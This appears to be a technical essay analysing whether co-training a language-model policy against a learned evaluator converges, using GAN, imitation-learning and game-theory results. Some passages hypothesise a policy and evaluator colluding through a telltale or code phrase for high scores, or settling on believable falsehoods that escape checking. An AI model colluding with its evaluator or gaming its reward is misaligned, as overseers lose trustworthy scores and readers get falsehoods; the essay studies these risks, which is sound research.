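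An equilibrium can exist even when the generator is limited. In a variant where the generator's outputs are too spread out instead of too narrow, Farnia and Ozdaglar found one for two versions of the GAN that use a different measure of distance. Randomization also helps, because a generator that chooses with equal probability between a left-shifted and a right-shifted distribution can cover both sides at once. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees an equilibrium when both players can randomize over a finite set of strategies. Arora and colleagues use this idea to construct an approximate equilibrium from a mixture of roughly $n/\varepsilon^2$ generators, assuming that a generator can be made to produce any single output. Their discriminator assigns 1/2 to every input, so it can't distinguish real data from generated data.

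Farnia and Ozdaglar also tested whether real GANs end at an equilibrium. They trained three standard versions on handwritten digits and on faces for 200,000 generator steps, froze the discriminator, and kept training the generator for another 10,000. At an equilibrium, the generator could not have lowered its objective. In all six cases the objective fell quickly and the images lost all their quality. When the researchers instead let the discriminator adjust slightly at each step, the images stayed much the same. Taking the final evaluator out of a league and using it as a fixed reward model would probably cause similar trouble, because its scores may only be meaningful while it can still respond to the policy.

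### Imitating behavior over time

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL; Ho and Ermon, 2016) extended the game to behavior that unfolds over time, such as a simulated robot's walk. It compares the policy with an expert by their occupancy measures, $\rho_\pi$ and $\rho_E$, which record how often each is in a given situation and takes a given action there, with later moments counting for less.

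Their main theorem is about inverse reinforcement learning with a penalty $\psi(c)$ on the learned cost function $c$, where a cost is a negative reward. Suppose we learn the cost function that best separates the expert from other policies, and then train a policy to minimize that cost while keeping its behavior as random as possible. The result is the policy that minimizes

$$\psi^*(\rho_\pi-\rho_E)-H(\pi),\qquad \psi^*(z)=\sup_c\Big[\sum_{s,a} z(s,a)\,c(s,a)-\psi(c)\Big]$$

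where $H(\pi)$ measures the policy's randomness. The penalty on the evaluator therefore determines which differences from the expert count, and how much.

In the summary example, the policy's shares during training differ from the seed's by −0.3, −0.2 and 0.5. With no penalty, the evaluator can assign unlimited costs, so any difference counts as infinite and the policy must match the seed's shares exactly. If costs must lie between −1 and 1, the difference counts as 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1. If the evaluator can only assign costs by fluency and all three summaries are equally fluent, the difference counts as zero and the policy can keep producing falsehoods. The penalty, which developers write, is the factor other than the seed that decides the endpoint here.

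Ho and Ermon rejected exact matching because, with a finite set of demonstrations, it would forbid the policy from doing anything the expert was not recorded doing. Restricting the cost to a few hand-chosen features constrains the policy too little, because those features can miss what the expert is doing. They chose a penalty that again yields the Jensen–Shannon divergence and relied on small neural networks to generalize. On most of the harder tasks in their physics simulations, the policies almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, even with few demonstrations. Limited models can evidently generalize well, though physical control may be a favorable case because similar movements usually have similar results.

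A penalty can also make the evaluator unique. *On the Global Convergence of Imitation Learning* (2019) uses a strongly convex penalty to do this in a class of linear control problems. But in the summary example, a slight penalty on scores far from 1/4 would fix C's score at 1/4 without providing any information about C.

### Getting a reward back out

An evaluator that gives 1/2 to everything cannot serve as a reward, as Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out about GAIL. Their method, AIRL, builds the policy's own probabilities into the evaluator:

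$$D(s,a)=\frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a\mid s)}$$

The evaluator now equals 1/2 when $f=\log\pi$, so $f$ still ranks outputs after $D$ becomes constant. For the seed in the table, $f$ is −0.51 for A and −0.92 for B. AIRL also rewards the policy for randomness, which keeps it sampling C as long as C's score is finite. Each sample of C gives the evaluator another negative example. In principle this removes the evaluator's freedom off the support, although no policy can sample every possible text.

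The recovered ranking reflects only frequency in the seed. If detailed summaries are rarer there because they take longer to write, $f$ will give them lower scores even if readers prefer them.

When actions have later consequences, $f$ also mixes the immediate reward with expectations about the future, the ambiguity that Cao and colleagues described. AIRL therefore splits $f$ into a reward $g(s)$ that depends only on the situation and a correction for the future, $\gamma h(s')-h(s)$, where $s'$ is the next situation. Fu and colleagues proved that $g$ recovers the true reward up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the situation, actions have predictable results, and the environment is "decomposable". In a decomposable environment, the sum of a function of the current situation and a function of the next can be separated into those two functions.

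Text meets the second condition because adding a word has a predictable result. If the situation is the text so far, a reward for the finished text could also meet the first. But text fails the third because the next situation contains the current one. Any function of the text so far is also a function of the text one word later, so no method can separate the two parts of the sum. AIRL's guarantee therefore does not apply to language models that write word by word.

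### Self-play with a language model

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, use a single language model for both roles. In each round of their method, SPIN, the previous version of the model answers the prompts in a fixed human dataset, and the new version learns to prefer the human answers to those. If $\pi_t$ is the previous version and $\lambda$ sets the strength of a penalty for moving away from it, the implied evaluator is

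$$f(x,y)=\lambda\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}$$

apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. An answer scores highly if the new version is more likely to produce it than the old one was. Chen and colleagues proved that the objective reaches its global optimum only when the model's distribution matches the human one. At that point the two versions are the same, the ratio is 1, and every answer scores zero. SPIN thus has none of the GAN's freedom off the support, but only because its evaluator has no standard of its own.

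In *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put SPIN and GAIL into one framework, where methods again differ mainly in the penalty on the evaluator. They argue that SPIN's rewards can grow without limit and propose a quadratic penalty with weight $c$ that keeps them between $-1/c$ and $1/c$. For the training policy in the table and $c=1$, the best rewards are 1/3 for A and B and −1 for C.

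The convergence theorem depends on bounded rewards and limits how much the policy and the evaluator could still gain by deviating. This limit is proportional to the square of the largest reward divided by the square root of the number of rounds, so doubling the largest reward means sixteen times as many rounds for the same guarantee. The theorem covers the average of all the policies produced during training, whereas developers normally use the last one. It also assumes that the model can represent the human distribution and that the evaluator can represent the true reward. Li and colleagues also note that the whole approach can teach the wrong lesson, because it favors human answers and some of them are no better than the model's.

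### Equal value and interchangeable equilibria

A zero-sum game can have many equilibria, but its players don't need to coordinate on one. Suppose $(g_1,D_1)$ and $(g_2,D_2)$ are both equilibria of the GAN game. Because neither player can gain by switching to its choice from the other pair,

$$V(g_1,D_1)\le V(g_2,D_1)\le V(g_2,D_2)\le V(g_1,D_2)\le V(g_1,D_1)$$

The chain begins and ends with the same value, so all four values are equal, and $(g_1,D_2)$ and $(g_2,D_1)$ are also equilibria. In the GAN game the common value is $-\log 4$. The two drivers on the narrow road cannot mix equilibria this way, because they collide if one follows "keep left" and the other follows "keep right". Ho and Ermon's proof uses interchangeability to pair a policy and a cost function that come from separate optimizations.

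The argument relies on comparing each player's choice with every alternative, however distant. Gradient training checks at most for stability against small changes, and pairs that are stable only in this sense can have different values and may not be interchangeable. Pairs with equal value are also equal only by the game's own measure. The evaluators that give the falsehood 0 and 1/2 are interchangeable for the policy, but only the one that gives it 0 would be useful for catching falsehoods.

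### Does a zero-sum game rule out collusion?

Bricman argued that the policy and the evaluator have no reason to collude because they cannot both win. This is correct for the pure GAN game, since no agreement could leave both better off.

That gives people only limited protection, because they are not players in the game. If neither model sees the news articles, the two can settle on believable summaries without colluding, and the outcome for readers is the same as if they had colluded. The claim also depends on the game being zero-sum, and *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), a guide to GANs, describes the zero-sum version as mainly of theoretical interest.

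A departure from the zero-sum game is harmless if it only adds a term that depends on one player's own choices. Such a term doesn't affect how the other player should respond, so we can add it to $V$ and treat the game as zero-sum again. The KL penalty on the policy is such a term, and so is a bonus from a program that checks answers. They can move the equilibrium away from the seed distribution, but any equilibria remain interchangeable. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) recommends another harmless departure, one-sided label smoothing. It trains the discriminator towards, say, 0.9 instead of 1 on real data, which lowers the equilibrium score from 1/2 to 0.45.

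Early in training, when the discriminator easily rejects the generator's outputs, Goodfellow and colleagues have the generator maximize $\log D$ instead of minimizing $\log(1-D)$, because this gives it a stronger training signal. The game is then no longer zero-sum. If the generator can produce any distribution, the equilibria stay the same, because producing only the highest-scoring outputs is optimal under both objectives. A limited generator has to trade off some outputs against others, and the two objectives weight them differently.

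Feature matching, another technique from Salimans and colleagues, changes the game more. The generator tries to match the average activity that real data produce in an inner layer of the discriminator, while the discriminator trains as before. If the discriminator halved that activity and doubled the weights applied to it, its scores would not change, but the generator's loss would fall to a quarter. One player can therefore gain without the other losing.

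Bricman's additions have a similar effect. Suppose the evaluator earns a bonus for recognizing which stage of training an output came from, and the policy makes this easy by including a telltale phrase. If the phrase earns the evaluator 0.3, the evaluator could lose 0.1 in the main game by scoring such outputs higher, and both would still come out ahead. In a single round, the evaluator would do better to take the bonus and keep its scores low, so ordinary updates should not lead to this exchange. "Future exploitation" weakens that protection because it adjusts the evaluator based on how the policy will respond, and lenient scores now might bring more telltale phrases later. The example is contrived, but it shows that the zero-sum argument does not cover the full proposal.

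## Whether training reaches an equilibrium: theorems and measurements from GANs

The proof that the idealized GAN game has an equilibrium assumes that each player can move directly to its best response. Gradient training instead changes both players in small steps, each in response to the other's current strategy. It can fail to reach an equilibrium even when there is only one and it is easy to find by hand.

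### A game that gradient steps cannot settle

Suppose one player chooses a number $x$ and tries to make the product $xy$ small, while the other chooses $y$ and tries to make it large. The only equilibrium is $x=y=0$. With a step size of $\alpha$, simultaneous gradient steps are

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\alpha y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\alpha x_t$$

From $(1,0)$, steps of 0.1 lead to $(1,0.1)$ and then to $(0.99,0.2)$. The second player keeps raising $y$ for as long as $x$ is positive. By the time $x$ gets down to 0, $y$ is large and pushes $x$ on past it. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization*, square the two updates and add them. The cross terms cancel, so the distance $r_t$ from the equilibrium grows by the same factor at every step:

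$$r_{t+1}=r_t\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$$

With a step size of 0.1, the pair circles the equilibrium once every 63 steps, and its distance from the equilibrium grows about 1.64-fold in 100 steps. A thousand steps of size 0.01 take the pair about as far around the equilibrium but increase the distance by only 5%. No step size brings the pair closer.

A small change to the updates makes training converge in this particular game. In "optimistic" gradient training, each player doubles its current step and subtracts its previous one, which roughly anticipates the opponent's next move. Liang and Stokes (2019) proved in *Interaction Matters* that the pair then approaches the equilibrium exponentially fast. At their recommended step size, about 0.35, a pair that starts at a distance of 1 from the equilibrium needs at most 102 steps to come within 0.01 of it. After the same number of ordinary steps of that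 size, the pair would be about 400 away.

### The Dirac-GAN

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, found the same circling in a GAN with only two parameters, which they call the Dirac-GAN. The data consist of a single point at 0, and the generator always produces a single point $\theta$. The discriminator gives any point $x$ the score $\psi x$, with high scores marking fakes. The generator tries to lower $f(\psi\theta)+f(0)$ and the discriminator tries to raise it, where $f(t)=-\log(1+e^{-t})$ is the usual GAN loss. With infinitely small steps, training follows

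$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-f'(\psi\theta)\,\psi,\qquad \frac{d\psi}{dt}=f'(\psi\theta)\,\theta$$

If we multiply the first equation by $\theta$ and the second by $\psi$ and add the results, the right-hand sides cancel. So $\theta^2+\psi^2$ never changes, and the pair moves around a circle forever. The discriminator's slope is steepest when the generator reaches the data, so the generator overshoots.

The eigenvalues of the system near its equilibrium contain the same information. The real part of an eigenvalue is the rate at which a small displacement grows or shrinks, and the imaginary part is the rate at which it rotates around the equilibrium. The Dirac-GAN's eigenvalues are $\pm f'(0)\,i$, or $\pm 0.5i$, so displacements rotate without shrinking. Simultaneous updates with a finite step size spiral outward, as in the $xy$ game. Alternating updates, which GAN developers normally use, settled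 into stable cycles in Mescheder and colleagues' simulations.

The remedy is to penalize the discriminator for having a slope at the data, by subtracting $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$ from its objective. The eigenvalues become

$$-\frac{\gamma}{2}\pm\sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4}-f'(0)^2}$$

With $\gamma=0.2$ the eigenvalues are $-0.1\pm0.49i$, so the generator and discriminator spiral inward and lose about 72% of their displacement from the equilibrium on each turn. With $\gamma=1$ they stop spiraling and move directly toward the equilibrium, as in ordinary optimization. A stronger penalty slows convergence. At $\gamma=4$ one eigenvalue is only −0.06, because the discriminator is so flat that it barely guides the generator.

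In full-sized networks, the penalty applies to the squared slope of the discriminator's score at real data points. Mescheder and colleagues proved that training with this penalty converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium and takes small enough steps. They assume that the generator can reproduce the data distribution exactly, that the discriminator can detect any departure from it, and that the equilibria form a smooth surface, since many parameter settings describe the same network. Earlier work proved local convergence without any penalty, but mainly for data that fill the space around them. Images occupy a thin surface in the space of all possible pixel values, and the plain GAN objective does not flatten the discriminator in directions that lead off that surface.

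This stability has a drawback for an oversight league. In Mescheder and colleagues' two-dimensional experiments, the penalty produced discriminators that were zero throughout a neighborhood of the data. An evaluator trained with this penalty would give almost the same score to a seed summary and a near copy with one wrong figure, if the two were close together in whatever space the penalty uses.

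Qin, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks by Solving Ordinary Differential Equations*, blame the finite steps instead. They gave one player of the $xy$ game a weak pull towards zero and took 200 steps of size 0.2. Over that time, the exact path moves in to about 14% of its starting distance from zero, but ordinary gradient steps end up about seven times farther out than they began. Heun's method, which averages the slopes at the beginning and end of each step, converged. They argue that real GANs always have some pull of this kind, because part of the discriminator's loss depends only on real data. In the Dirac-GAN that part is constant, so it exerts no pull. Their disagreement with Mescheder and colleagues is therefore about whether large networks have directions in which the real data exert no pull, which a two-parameter example can't settle.

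### What the general theorems assume

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, proved convergence for full GANs by giving the two networks separate step sizes. The generator's steps must shrink faster than the discriminator's, so that the discriminator in effect finishes learning before the generator has moved much. The theorem needs further conditions:

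- The gradients vary smoothly, which excludes networks built from the common ReLU unit.
- The gradient noise averages to zero and has limited variance, and the parameters stay bounded.
- For every fixed generator, the discriminator has a stable resting point that shifts smoothly as the generator changes.
- The generator has a stable resting point once we take the discriminator's response into account.

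The last two conditions assume much of what one would like to prove. The Dirac-GAN violates the third condition, because the discriminator can always improve by making its slope steeper unless the generator is exactly at 0. Mescheder and colleagues found that separate step sizes did not help with the Dirac-GAN.

Heusel and colleagues call the resulting endpoint a local Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by a small change alone. Their conditions don't guarantee that. Daskalakis and Panageas give an example in which $x$ tries to lower and $y$ tries to raise

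$$f(x,y)=-\tfrac18x^2-\tfrac12y^2+\tfrac35xy$$

The point $(0,0)$ is not an equilibrium, because the first player could gain by moving in either direction if $y$ stayed fixed. But if $x$ moves to 1, the second player's best response is $y=0.6$, and at $(1,0.6)$ the first player does better by moving back towards 0. Gradient training therefore converges to $(0,0)$ from nearby, and the example also satisfies the two resting-point conditions. In co-training, this would be a policy that could exploit its evaluator if the evaluator were frozen, but cannot do so while the evaluator keeps adjusting.

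Daskalakis and Panageas proved that, from almost every starting point, gradient training avoids the points that are unstable under its own updates. But the stable points can include ones that are not equilibria, and optimistic training has even more of them. They constructed a function with exactly one local equilibrium in a square and ran both methods from 10,000 random starts:

| Where the run ended | Ordinary steps | Optimistic steps |
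|---|---|---|
| The local equilibrium | 78% | 35.4% |
| Stable points that are not equilibria | 19% | 54.8% |
| No convergence | 3% | 9.8% |

The method that solves the $xy$ game did much worse on this one. In a second test with ten parameters, optimistic steps did better, reaching a planted equilibrium in 87% of runs compared with 79.3%. So factors other than the seed can determine the endpoint, including the choice of optimizer and whatever selects among several stable equilibria.

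Training can also settle into a pattern that contains no resting point at all. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, add a small term to the $xy$ game:

$$\Phi(x,y)=xy+\varepsilon\left(\tfrac12y^2-\tfrac14y^4\right)$$

The extra term pushes $y$ away from 0 when $y$ is small and back towards 0 when $y$ is large. The pair spirals outward near the origin and inward far from it, so paths from both sides approach a closed loop with a radius of about 1.15. However small $\varepsilon$ is, optimistic training and several related methods that converge in the exact $xy$ game end up on this loop once their steps have become small enough.

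Their general theorem covers ordinary, optimistic and alternating updates, including several discriminator steps for each generator step. It assumes a smooth objective, no persistent outward push far from the origin, unbiased gradient noise, and step sizes that shrink to zero at a suitable rate. Under these conditions, all the methods eventually follow the same underlying flow. If that flow has an attracting loop, any of the methods will probably converge to it if it starts nearby. In another example, a stable solution lies inside a loop that repels every path from outside, so training is unlikely to find the solution. Hsieh and colleagues say it is an open question whether such loops occur in large GANs.

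### Impossibility results

In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2003), Hart and Mas-Colell proved that a large class of update rules cannot guarantee convergence to equilibrium, even in games with a unique equilibrium. These rules are uncoupled, meaning that each player's changes do not depend on the other players' payoff functions. Their later paper, *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, showed that if a game has an equilibrium in which nobody randomizes, players who experiment randomly and recall the last two rounds can reach one with certainty. However, this method is a random search, which would be hopeless over the parameters of a large neural network.

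Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, let the players know everything about the game. They considered all continuous, deterministic rules in which the current pair of strategies alone determines the next. In one variant of rock-paper-scissors, the equilibria form a closed loop with six sides. The space of all strategy pairs has no hole, so a continuous motion cannot gather all of it onto the loop, and some starting points must end up elsewhere. The result also holds in a family of similar games for approximate equilibria, in which a player could still gain up to about 0.09 by changing strategy, on a payoff scale from 0 to 1.

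In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out two limits of this theorem. The original game depends on numerical coincidences that almost no game has, and the theorem uses a demanding definition of convergence, under which the rule must treat all the equilibria on the loop alike. If every path only has to end at some equilibrium, the trivial rule of picking an equilibrium and moving straight towards it works in every game. But taking even one step requires finding the equilibrium first. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that any rule that always converges must have steps that are too hard to compute, unless equilibria turn out to be easy to find.

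Neither theorem rules out convergence in the pure GAN game. In a zero-sum game each player can work out the other's payoffs from its own, so requiring uncoupled rules doesn't restrict the players, and Milionis and colleagues note that several rules do converge in zero-sum games with finitely many strategies. The theorems are more relevant when the game is no longer zero-sum because the evaluator and the policy have separate objectives, as they do with Bricman's additions. In GANs, the main obstacle to convergence is the use of neural networks. The value of the idealized game is linear in the policy's probabilities and concave in the evaluator's scores, and there are methods that converge for games with this structure. But the value loses this structure when it is written as a function of the network parameters.

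### Measurements on trained GANs

Farnia and Ozdaglar's frozen-discriminator test suggested that successful GANs do not stop at Nash equilibria. Sidheekh, Aimen and Krishnan confirmed this in *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021). They trained a GAN for 100 passes through CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, until it produced convincing images. When they then trained only the generator, its loss fell but the images were ruined. They also measured the curvature of the generator's loss. At a local equilibrium the loss would curve upward in every direction, but in the directions where it curved most, they found both upward and downward curvature. Tests on handwritten digits and faces gave similar results. Hugo Berard and colleagues had reported in 2020 that GANs rotate around stable points during training, and that such a point can be a saddle of the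 generator's loss even though the GAN produces good samples.

A common measure of distance from equilibrium is the duality gap, which adds up what the two players could gain by each switching to its best response:

$$\max_{D'}V(g,D')-\min_{g'}V(g',D)$$

In the earlier example, a policy produces a smooth falsehood half the time and faces its best evaluator. The evaluator cannot raise the value above −0.955, but the policy could lower it to −1.504 by dropping the falsehood, so the gap is 0.549. At equilibrium the gap is zero whether the evaluator scores the falsehood 0 or 1/2, so even a perfect measurement of convergence would not distinguish a useful evaluator from a useless one.

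In practice, researchers estimate the duality gap by training a copy of each player while the other player is held fixed. Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues (2020), in *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training*, showed that this estimate can be zero at points that are not equilibria. At $(0,0)$ in Daskalakis and Panageas's example, the slope is zero in both directions, so a copy of the first player that starts there never moves, even though it could gain by moving. Randomly nudging each copy before training it fixes this.

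The 2021 paper also changes the definition. Its proximal duality gap lets the discriminator adjust to a change in the generator, with a penalty of $\lambda$ times the squared size of the adjustment. As $\lambda$ grows without bound, the gap tests for an ordinary Nash equilibrium. When $\lambda$ is zero, it tests for a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the generator commits first and the discriminator responds. In Daskalakis and Panageas's example, $(0,0)$ passes the test whenever $\lambda$ is below 0.22. The new definition fits trained GANs better than the old one.

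Qin and colleagues measured whether GANs stay where they arrive. They trained for a million updates on CIFAR-10 and scored the images by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images inside a pretrained image classifier, with lower values being better. SN-GAN is a standard design that limits how steep the discriminator can be, and Adam is the usual optimizer for such networks:

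| Method | Best FID during training | FID at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SN-GAN | 21.71 | 26.16 |
| More accurate steps | 17.66 | 18.05 |
| More accurate steps, scaled by Adam | 17.47 | 23.20 |

SN-GAN reached its best state during training and then got worse. With more accurate steps, the final images were nearly as good as the best ones, and both networks' losses stayed close to their equilibrium values. The middle row supports the view that step errors cause much of the instability, but the method also penalizes large gradients, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to accuracy. Scaling by Adam led to an equally good best score, but most of the benefit was gone by the end of training.

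Image GANs have since become much more stable. R3GAN, which Yiwen Huang and colleagues presented in 2024, applies the slope penalty to both real and generated images and has the discriminator compare the two in pairs. They proved local convergence for this combination, and it outperformed StyleGAN2, a more elaborate GAN, without most of StyleGAN2's special techniques. Training two networks against each other therefore need not be unstable. But the proof again covers only training that starts close to an equilibrium, and Huang and colleagues had at least tens of thousands of real images and an independent measure of quality.

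### Algorithms that converge against a fixed judge

Some alignment algorithms have a final policy that provably converges, whereas Li and colleagues' theorem covers only the average of all the policies during training. Two examples from 2024 are COMAL, by Yixin Liu and colleagues, and magnetic preference optimization, by Mingzhi Wang and colleagues. In both, a policy competes against another policy, while a fixed preference oracle gives the probability that people would prefer one answer to another. At equilibrium, the policy wins at least half the time on average against any rival. Such a policy exists even if preferences are circular, as in rock-paper-scissors, in which case it randomizes.

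Both algorithms penalize the policy for moving away from a reference policy and then move the reference. The $xy$ game shows why this works. Suppose each player's penalty is half the squared distance from a reference point. If the reference is $(1,0)$, the penalized game has its equilibrium at $(0.5,0.5)$, and gradient steps converge to it because the penalty adds an inward pull that the original game lacks. A developer who stopped there would have solved the penalized game but not the original, whose equilibrium is $(0,0)$. Making $(0.5,0.5)$ the new reference moves the penalized game's equilibrium to $(0,0.5)$, and the next round moves it to $(-0.25,0.25)$. The distance from $(0,0)$ shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt2$ each round.

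In these proofs, the oracle always gives the same verdict on the same pair of answers, so the equilibrium stays fixed while the policy approaches it. The expected win rate is also linear in each policy's probabilities, which makes the game a larger version of matching pennies. Co-training is harder because its evaluator keeps changing. If developers retrain the oracle on the policy's outputs, each retraining creates a new game with its own equilibrium, and proving convergence in each game does not prove that the sequence of equilibria converges. The proofs also treat the policy as a table of probabilities, while developers have to approximate each round with a neural network.

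A fixed oracle's judgment of every possible answer is also set before training begins, including its judgment of persuasive falsehoods that nobody has produced yet. If it ranks believable summaries above accurate ones, these algorithms will produce believable ones more reliably than ordinary training would. Their convergence results assume a finished evaluator, whereas an oversight league is supposed to produce the evaluator.

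### What "endpoint" means without convergence

When training cycles, the policy that developers end up with depends on when they stop. In the $xy$ game with steps of 0.1, stopping about 32 steps later reverses the signs of both $x$ and $y$. Training may still reach the same loop from every starting point, so the long-run pattern can be unique even though the final policy is not. If rewards repeatedly rise and collapse, as they do in some language-model runs, a single checkpoint is weak evidence of where training is heading.

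One response to cycling is to average over the cycle. In the $xy$ game, the average position is close to the equilibrium, and developers can average policies by choosing a saved policy at random for each answer. Averaging is guaranteed to work only in convex-concave games. In Hsieh and colleagues' examples, the average position settled at points where neither player would have stayed. The average can also be a bad policy. If a policy alternates between flattery and false precision as the evaluator learns to penalize each, the average flatters on some questions and invents figures on others.

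GAN developers usually keep the checkpoint with the best images. For SN-GAN in Qin and colleagues' experiment, this gives an FID of 21.71 instead of 26.16, though training later moved away from that better state. The choice relies on a measure from outside the game, so it is an anchor, and it may influence the result more than the equilibrium does. Developers of an oversight league would need a similar outside measure, such as human judgments that neither model trains on. If they chose the checkpoint by the evaluator's own scores, a later policy could look better than an earlier one only because the evaluator's scoring had drifted.

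## Theorems: how one equilibrium is selected among several

Training that reliably settles can still settle in different places if the game has more than one equilibrium. The usual example is the stag hunt, in which two people each decide whether to hunt a stag or forage for berries. Catching a stag takes both of them, while berries are certain. The table shows the payoff to the person choosing the row:

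| | The other hunts | The other forages |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 4 | 0 |
| Forage | 3 | 3 |

If the other person hunts with probability $q$, hunting yields $4q$ on average and foraging yields 3, so hunting is better only if $q$ exceeds 0.75. In one equilibrium both people hunt, and in another both forage. In a third, each person hunts with probability 0.75, but almost any small change moves the pair towards one of the other two.

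Suppose each person adjusts their own probability of hunting, $p$ or $q$, by small gradient steps:

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=4q-3,\qquad \frac{dq}{dt}=4p-3$$

Adding the equations shows that $p+q$ always moves away from 1.5. Pairs that start above 1.5 end up hunting and pairs that start below it end up foraging. If we draw both starting probabilities at random, only one pair in eight learns to hunt.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's 1988 theory of equilibrium selection distinguishes two ways one equilibrium can be better than another. Hunting is payoff dominant because it gives both people more. Foraging is risk dominant because it is the better choice for someone who thinks the other person is equally likely to do either, with a payoff of 3 against an average of 2 for hunting. Switching from foraging to hunting while the other person forages also loses 3, whereas switching from hunting to foraging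 while the other person hunts loses only 1.

### When a contest includes a coordination game

One might object that a policy and an evaluator are opponents, so a game about cooperation has little to do with them. For a pure zero-sum game this is right, since its equilibria are interchangeable and the players have nothing to coordinate on. But we can split any two-player game into a contest and a common interest. If the policy's payoff is $u_P$ and the evaluator's is $u_E$, then

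$$u_P=c+z,\quad u_E=c-z,\qquad c=\frac{u_P+u_E}{2},\quad z=\frac{u_P-u_E}{2}$$

The two models compete over $z$ and share an interest in $c$. In the pure GAN game $c$ is zero.

A small amount of common interest may leave the equilibrium unchanged. In matching pennies, suppose the evaluator wins on a match and the policy gets a bonus of $b$ for matching, so that the policy receives $b-1$ for a match and 1 for a mismatch. If $b$ is below 2, the only equilibrium is still for both to choose at random with equal odds. If $b$ is above 2, the policy also prefers to match, so both choosing heads and both choosing tails become equilibria.

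Co-training can give the policy and evaluator a common interest in several ways. Developers may reward agreement, as some prover–verifier games do when they reward one model for convincing another that is trained to judge correctly. They may also train the evaluator on the policy's highly rated outputs as new positive examples, which reinforces whatever convention the two models already share. Oversight leagues avoid this problem because they treat the policy's outputs as negative examples.

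If one network plays both roles and trains on the sum of the two objectives, their opposing terms cancel, leaving only $2c$. Developers can prevent this by blocking each objective's gradient from passing through the other role, but an update for one role still changes how the network plays the other.

A stag hunt might arise if the policy can attach a source to every claim in a summary and the evaluator can check sources instead of judging fluency. The policy gains from sourcing only if the evaluator checks, and the evaluator gains from checking only if there are sources to check. With the payoffs in the table, sourced and checked summaries would be the payoff-dominant equilibrium, but fluent, unsourced ones would have a basin seven times as large. These payoffs are training rewards, so a payoff-dominant equilibrium need not be good for readers. Two models that each received a reward of 4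 by settling on a code phrase for "give this a high score" would also be in a payoff-dominant equilibrium.

### Rare errors

In the gradient version, the starting point alone determines which equilibrium is reached. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) showed that a small amount of persistent noise can remove this dependence. Suppose ten people play the stag hunt, each against all nine others. In every round, a random few reconsider and switch to whichever choice would have given them a higher payoff against the others' last choices. If everyone hunts, or everyone forages, nobody has a reason to change.

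If each person does the wrong thing with a small probability $\varepsilon$ in every round, any state can lead to any other. In the long run, the process therefore spends a fixed share of its time in each state, wherever it started. When $\varepsilon$ is small, it spends almost all its time with everyone hunting or everyone foraging, and how it divides its time between the two depends on how many simultaneous errors it takes to get from each to the other.

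The hunt breaks up if three people forage by mistake, because each remaining hunter then faces six hunters among nine others, or 67%, and does better to forage. After only two errors, each would face seven, or 78%, and the hunt would recover. Seven people have to hunt by mistake to break up foraging. If people err in 1% of rounds, three specific people err together about once in a million rounds, and seven specific people about once in 100 trillion. The population therefore forages almost all the time, and that share approaches 100% as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. Game theorists call an equilibrium stochastically stable if its share of the time stays positive in this limit.

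In games with two actions and two such equilibria, the stable one is risk dominant if the population is large enough. The survey *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010) describes a related model by Peyton Young that is somewhat closer to co-training. Its players come from separate populations, such as buyers and sellers, and each sees only a sample of recent rounds. This model also selects the risk-dominant convention.

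An equilibrium is selected if leaving it takes more errors than reaching it from the worst starting point. With more than two equilibria, the one that takes the most errors to leave isn't always selected, because it may also be hard to reach. *Basins of Attraction* (Ellison, 2000) refines the count of errors by showing that the process moves between equilibria faster when it can stop at intermediate ones on the way.

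The selection can also depend on actions that nobody would sensibly choose. Weidenholzer gives an example, based on work by Kim and Wong and adapted here to the ten people. A third action, setting fire to the forest, costs the arsonist 90 in every encounter, and costs each hunter they meet 30 and each forager 60. Arson is never worthwhile, but if one person in a foraging population does it by mistake, the others average −4 from foraging and −3.3 from hunting, so they switch to hunting. It now takes one error to leave foraging and still three to leave hunting, so hunting is the stable equilibrium. In co-training, outputs that neither model favors could similarly affect which fixed point the pair reaches.

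### Errors that depend on the state

The count assumes that people err equally often in every state. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, point out that this assumption is odd if errors stand for experimentation, because people who already earn the highest payoff in the game have little reason to experiment. Suppose people in the stag hunt err with probability $\varepsilon$ when everyone forages but only $\varepsilon^3$ when everyone hunts. The three errors needed to end hunting then have probability $\varepsilon^9$, while the seven needed to end foraging have probability $\varepsilon^7$. For small $\varepsilon$, hunting is harder to end, so it is selected instead of foraging.

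Bergin and Lipman proved that this works in general. For any process with finitely many states, and any long-run distribution it could have without errors, we can choose error rates, as small as we like, that bring the noisy process's long-run distribution as close to that one as we like. In the stag hunt, we could make the population hunt all the time, forage all the time, or split its time in any proportion. The theorem needs only mild conditions. Errors must make every state reachable, the process must change continuously with the error rates, and the chance of leaving a state may depend on that state's error rate but not on other states' error rates. So the selection comes from assumptions about how error rates differ between states, not from small errors alone.

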